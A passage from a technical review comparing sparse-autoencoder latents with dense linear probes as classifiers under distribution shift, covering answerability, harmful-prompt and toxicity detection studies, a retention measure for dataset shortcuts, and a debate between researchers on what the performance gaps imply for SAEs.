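On SQuAD itself, the best single latents of a Gemma 2 SAE were about 80% accurate, while the dense probe was about 90% accurate. Both had uneven results on the other datasets. At layer 31, several latents and the dense probe did well on Equation. A few of the top latents matched the dense probe on IDK, and a few also did reasonably well on Celebrity, where the dense probe did poorly. The latents did badly on BoolQ. Using several latents together improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it was no better than using the best single latent.

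The dictionary contained better latents for the other datasets. When Heindrich and colleagues selected latents on each dataset separately, the best one always exceeded 80%. These often differed from the latents selected on SQuAD, which suggests that the usual selection method fails even when a suitable latent exists. However, a latent that does well on one dataset may be detecting how that dataset was built. For example, the unanswerable questions in BoolQ pair a passage with a question about a similar passage.

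The main comparison uses pre-activations, the latents' values before the SAE applies its cutoffs. A pre-activation is a linear function of the activation, so each of these "latents" is a dense probe with a fixed direction, and none can go silent. After the cutoffs, fewer latents were useful because many were inactive, but the overall pattern of transfer was the same, so the cutoffs are probably not the main reason for the uneven transfer in this case. Perhaps the model has no single direction for answerability and represents a missing variable differently from an unknown name.

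A transfer score from a single dense probe can also be unreliable. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten dense probes on different random samples of SQuAD. The probes' directions were very similar, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied strongly. This may be because accuracy depends on a cutoff chosen on SQuAD. A probe can rank the new questions well and still put most of them on the same side of that cutoff.

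### Results from 2026

Newer SAE designs had brought little improvement in probe quality by the end of 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs, from the original ReLU SAE to Matryoshka SAEs, and found a slight upward trend that wasn't statistically significant.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a later workshop paper from the security company Zenity, confirms that SAEs lag behind dense probes but is less favourable to dense probes than Smith and colleagues' study was. It uses 18 datasets of harmless and malicious prompts, about 105,000 prompts in all, and tests classifiers on each dataset after training them on the others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the dense probe's AUC was 0.996 when the training and test examples came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. A classifier on SAE latents scored 0.838 on new datasets. When HarmBench was the new dataset, the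 main version of the dense probe classified only 43% of prompts correctly.

Fomin also measured how much the weight of each latent depends on a single dataset. If $v_j$ is the weight of latent $j$ in the full classifier and $v_j^{(-D)}$ its weight without dataset $D$, the latent's retention is

$$r_j = \min_D \frac{v_j^{(-D)}}{v_j}$$

A latent whose weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when one dataset is left out has a retention of at most 0.125. By this measure, 28–44% of the most important latents were dataset shortcuts, depending on the model. The analysis included a newer Gemma Scope 2 SAE, for Gemma 3 27B. The SAE latents also predicted a prompt's source dataset more accurately than the raw activations did (96.6% compared with 89%).

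Low retention doesn't always mean a latent is spurious. If only one dataset contains malicious instructions hidden in tool output, a latent that correctly detects them would lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Weight can also move between latents that fire on the same prompts. The estimated share of shortcuts may therefore be too high, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a classifier on latents naturally ignores spurious cues.

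Some detectors built on a few latents work well. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the documentation for a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a detector for toxic text that needs no trained weights. It selects up to ten latents that fire more often on toxic examples than on clean ones, and flags a text if any of them fires on any token. At the best layer, the detector had an F1 above 0.90 on English. Latents selected on English text also transferred to many other languages, more reliably in the larger of two models. The selected latents overlapped much more between closely related languages than between distant ones.

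A detector that flags a text when any of its latents fires can still catch a toxic text when some of them are silent. But each added latent can also fire spuriously. Half of the test texts were toxic, so even a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67. The detector's precision would be much lower where toxic text is rare.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested a shift in which every concept is familiar but some combinations are new. For example, the training data might contain concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. SAEs and linear probes both failed on the new combinations in synthetic data. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with a search for the best sparse code for each input:

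$$\min_{h}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - W h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

This search recovered the concepts almost perfectly when the dictionary $W$ contained the true concept directions, but it didn't close the gap when $W$ contained the directions the SAE had learned. The main fault therefore lay in the dictionary rather than the encoder. The search also gave better probes than TopK SAEs on all eight datasets tested with Gemma 2 2B when it used a dictionary learned by a slower, classical method. That method is not yet a replacement for SAEs, because it also failed to learn good dictionaries when the number of concepts was large.

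### Which failure lowers the score

A low AUC doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose a latent fires on a share $r$ of the examples with the concept and a share $f$ of those without it, always with the same strength. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + r - f}{2}$$

The "living room" latent's AUC of 0.64 in French could mean that it fires on 28% of the positive examples and none of the negative ones, or that it fires on all the positive examples and 72% of the negative ones. Only the separate check of the French phrase supports the first explanation.

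The studies differ in which failures they can distinguish:

| Study | Silent latents | Spurious latents | No suitable latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | A reconstruction probe detects the loss, but can't separate it from a missing latent | Found some while cleaning the data | As for silent latents |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Direct check of one latent | Rough estimate from pruning | No test |
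| Heindrich and colleagues | Comparison before and after the cutoffs | No separate test | Search for the best latent on each dataset |
| Fomin | No test | Retention, with some false alarms | No test |
| *Qwen-Scope* | F1 combines misses and false alarms | As for silent latents | No test |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | Replacing the encoder shows whether it is at fault | Same test | Comparison with the true dictionary, in synthetic data |

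With labelled examples of the new data, a few comparisons would help show why a detector fails. If the latent's pre-activation still distinguishes the examples but its firing doesn't, the cutoff is removing the signal. If another latent does well when chosen on the new data, the detector uses the wrong latent for that data. If no latent or small group of latents works but a dense probe does, the dictionary probably lacks a suitable latent, or the concept is a mixture of many others.

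### What a gap says about SAEs

In an exchange about Smith and colleagues' results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the results don't test how well SAEs decompose activations. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, with nothing missing, he wouldn't necessarily expect sparse probes to generalize much better than dense ones. He thought the experiments instead test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

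A sparse probe can do worse than a dense probe even when no latent is silent, spurious or missing. Suppose the ideal score for harmful intent is the sum of 100 independent concepts of equal importance, and the SAE has a perfect latent for each. The sum of any 20 of these latents has a correlation of only $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$ with the ideal score, while a dense probe can use all 100 concepts.

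Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both Smith and colleagues' study and Kantamneni and colleagues', replied that the size of the gap matters. He would have been satisfied with an SAE that came close to the dense probe. A large gap suggests to him that the SAE has not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAE is poor. He argues that if the case for SAEs is that they are useful, failing at an important task counts against them either way. He also said that he lost confidence in SAEs because of many results together, including absorption, low sensitivity and failures on other tasks.

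The two positions are partly compatible. Marks is right that a sparse probe's failure alone can't show that the decomposition is wrong. But his objection doesn't explain the result for reconstructions, where the probe could use everything the SAE kept and still lost accuracy on the shifted data, which shouldn't happen with a perfect SAE. That loss is much smaller than the failure of single latents, though, so his explanation may also apply.

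Commenters on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's discussion of their study, raised similar objections. The study used one layer for all tasks, and a concept might have a clear direction only at another layer. In that case, a dense probe can combine many weak clues in a way that a sparse probe can't. One reply accepted that this favours dense probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a large difference.

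Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose or exclude latents based on their understanding of them. The pruning experiment is a limited version of this, in which a language model, rather than a person, chose from only eight latents, and the results were modest. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of whether a prompt fits a human definition of harm. An SAE might represent the model's own version of "harmful" well and still do badly on human labels.

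### Discovery and detection

Missed instances matter less when the aim is to discover unexpected patterns. If a pattern occurs 200 times in a dataset and a latent detects only 10% of the cases, it still fires about 20 times, which may be enough for a person to notice the pattern. The same latent used as a detector would miss about 180 cases. Spurious firings also do little harm in discovery if someone checks the patterns they suggest before acting on them.

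Kantamneni and colleagues give two examples. One latent distinguished human writing from AI writing with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation, which led them to discover that the dataset's AI texts more often ended with a full stop and its human texts with a space. Another latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, many of which the dataset CoLA had labelled as correct, such as "He will can go". Three language models voted on whether 1,000 of the sentences were grammatical, and the result differed from CoLA's label for a quarter of them. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the latent was considerably more accurate than a dense probe trained on the original labels.

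Dense probes could also make both discoveries. When the researchers ran the dense probe for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of general text, its highest scores were mostly on punctuation. But a dense probe combines all its cues into one score, so a strong cue may hide weaker ones, while an SAE lists many cues separately. Kantamneni and Engels also found the SAE considerably easier to use for this, because public tools already show what each latent fires on.

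Using latents to discover concepts can also fail under distribution shift. The search misses any concept that has no latent or whose latent is silent on the new data, and the results don't show that anything is missing. Failing to find a concept is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the data.

Once people have found a concept through a latent, they can often collect labelled examples and train a dense probe to detect it. Marks thinks SAEs could be most valuable where such examples are hard to get. For instance, it may be hard to find data that separate a model stating what it believes from a model stating what it thinks the user believes. With an SAE, someone could in principle recognize the unwanted latents by their labels and remove them from a classifier. He and his colleagues removed gender from a classifier of professions this way, although he acknowledges that deleting gendered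 words also works well there.

Ablating a latent to stop a classifier from using a concept also depends on the latent's recall, because the classifier can still use the concept wherever other latents encode it. For example, a latent for words that start with S can fail to fire on "short", where a latent for the word itself encodes the first letter.
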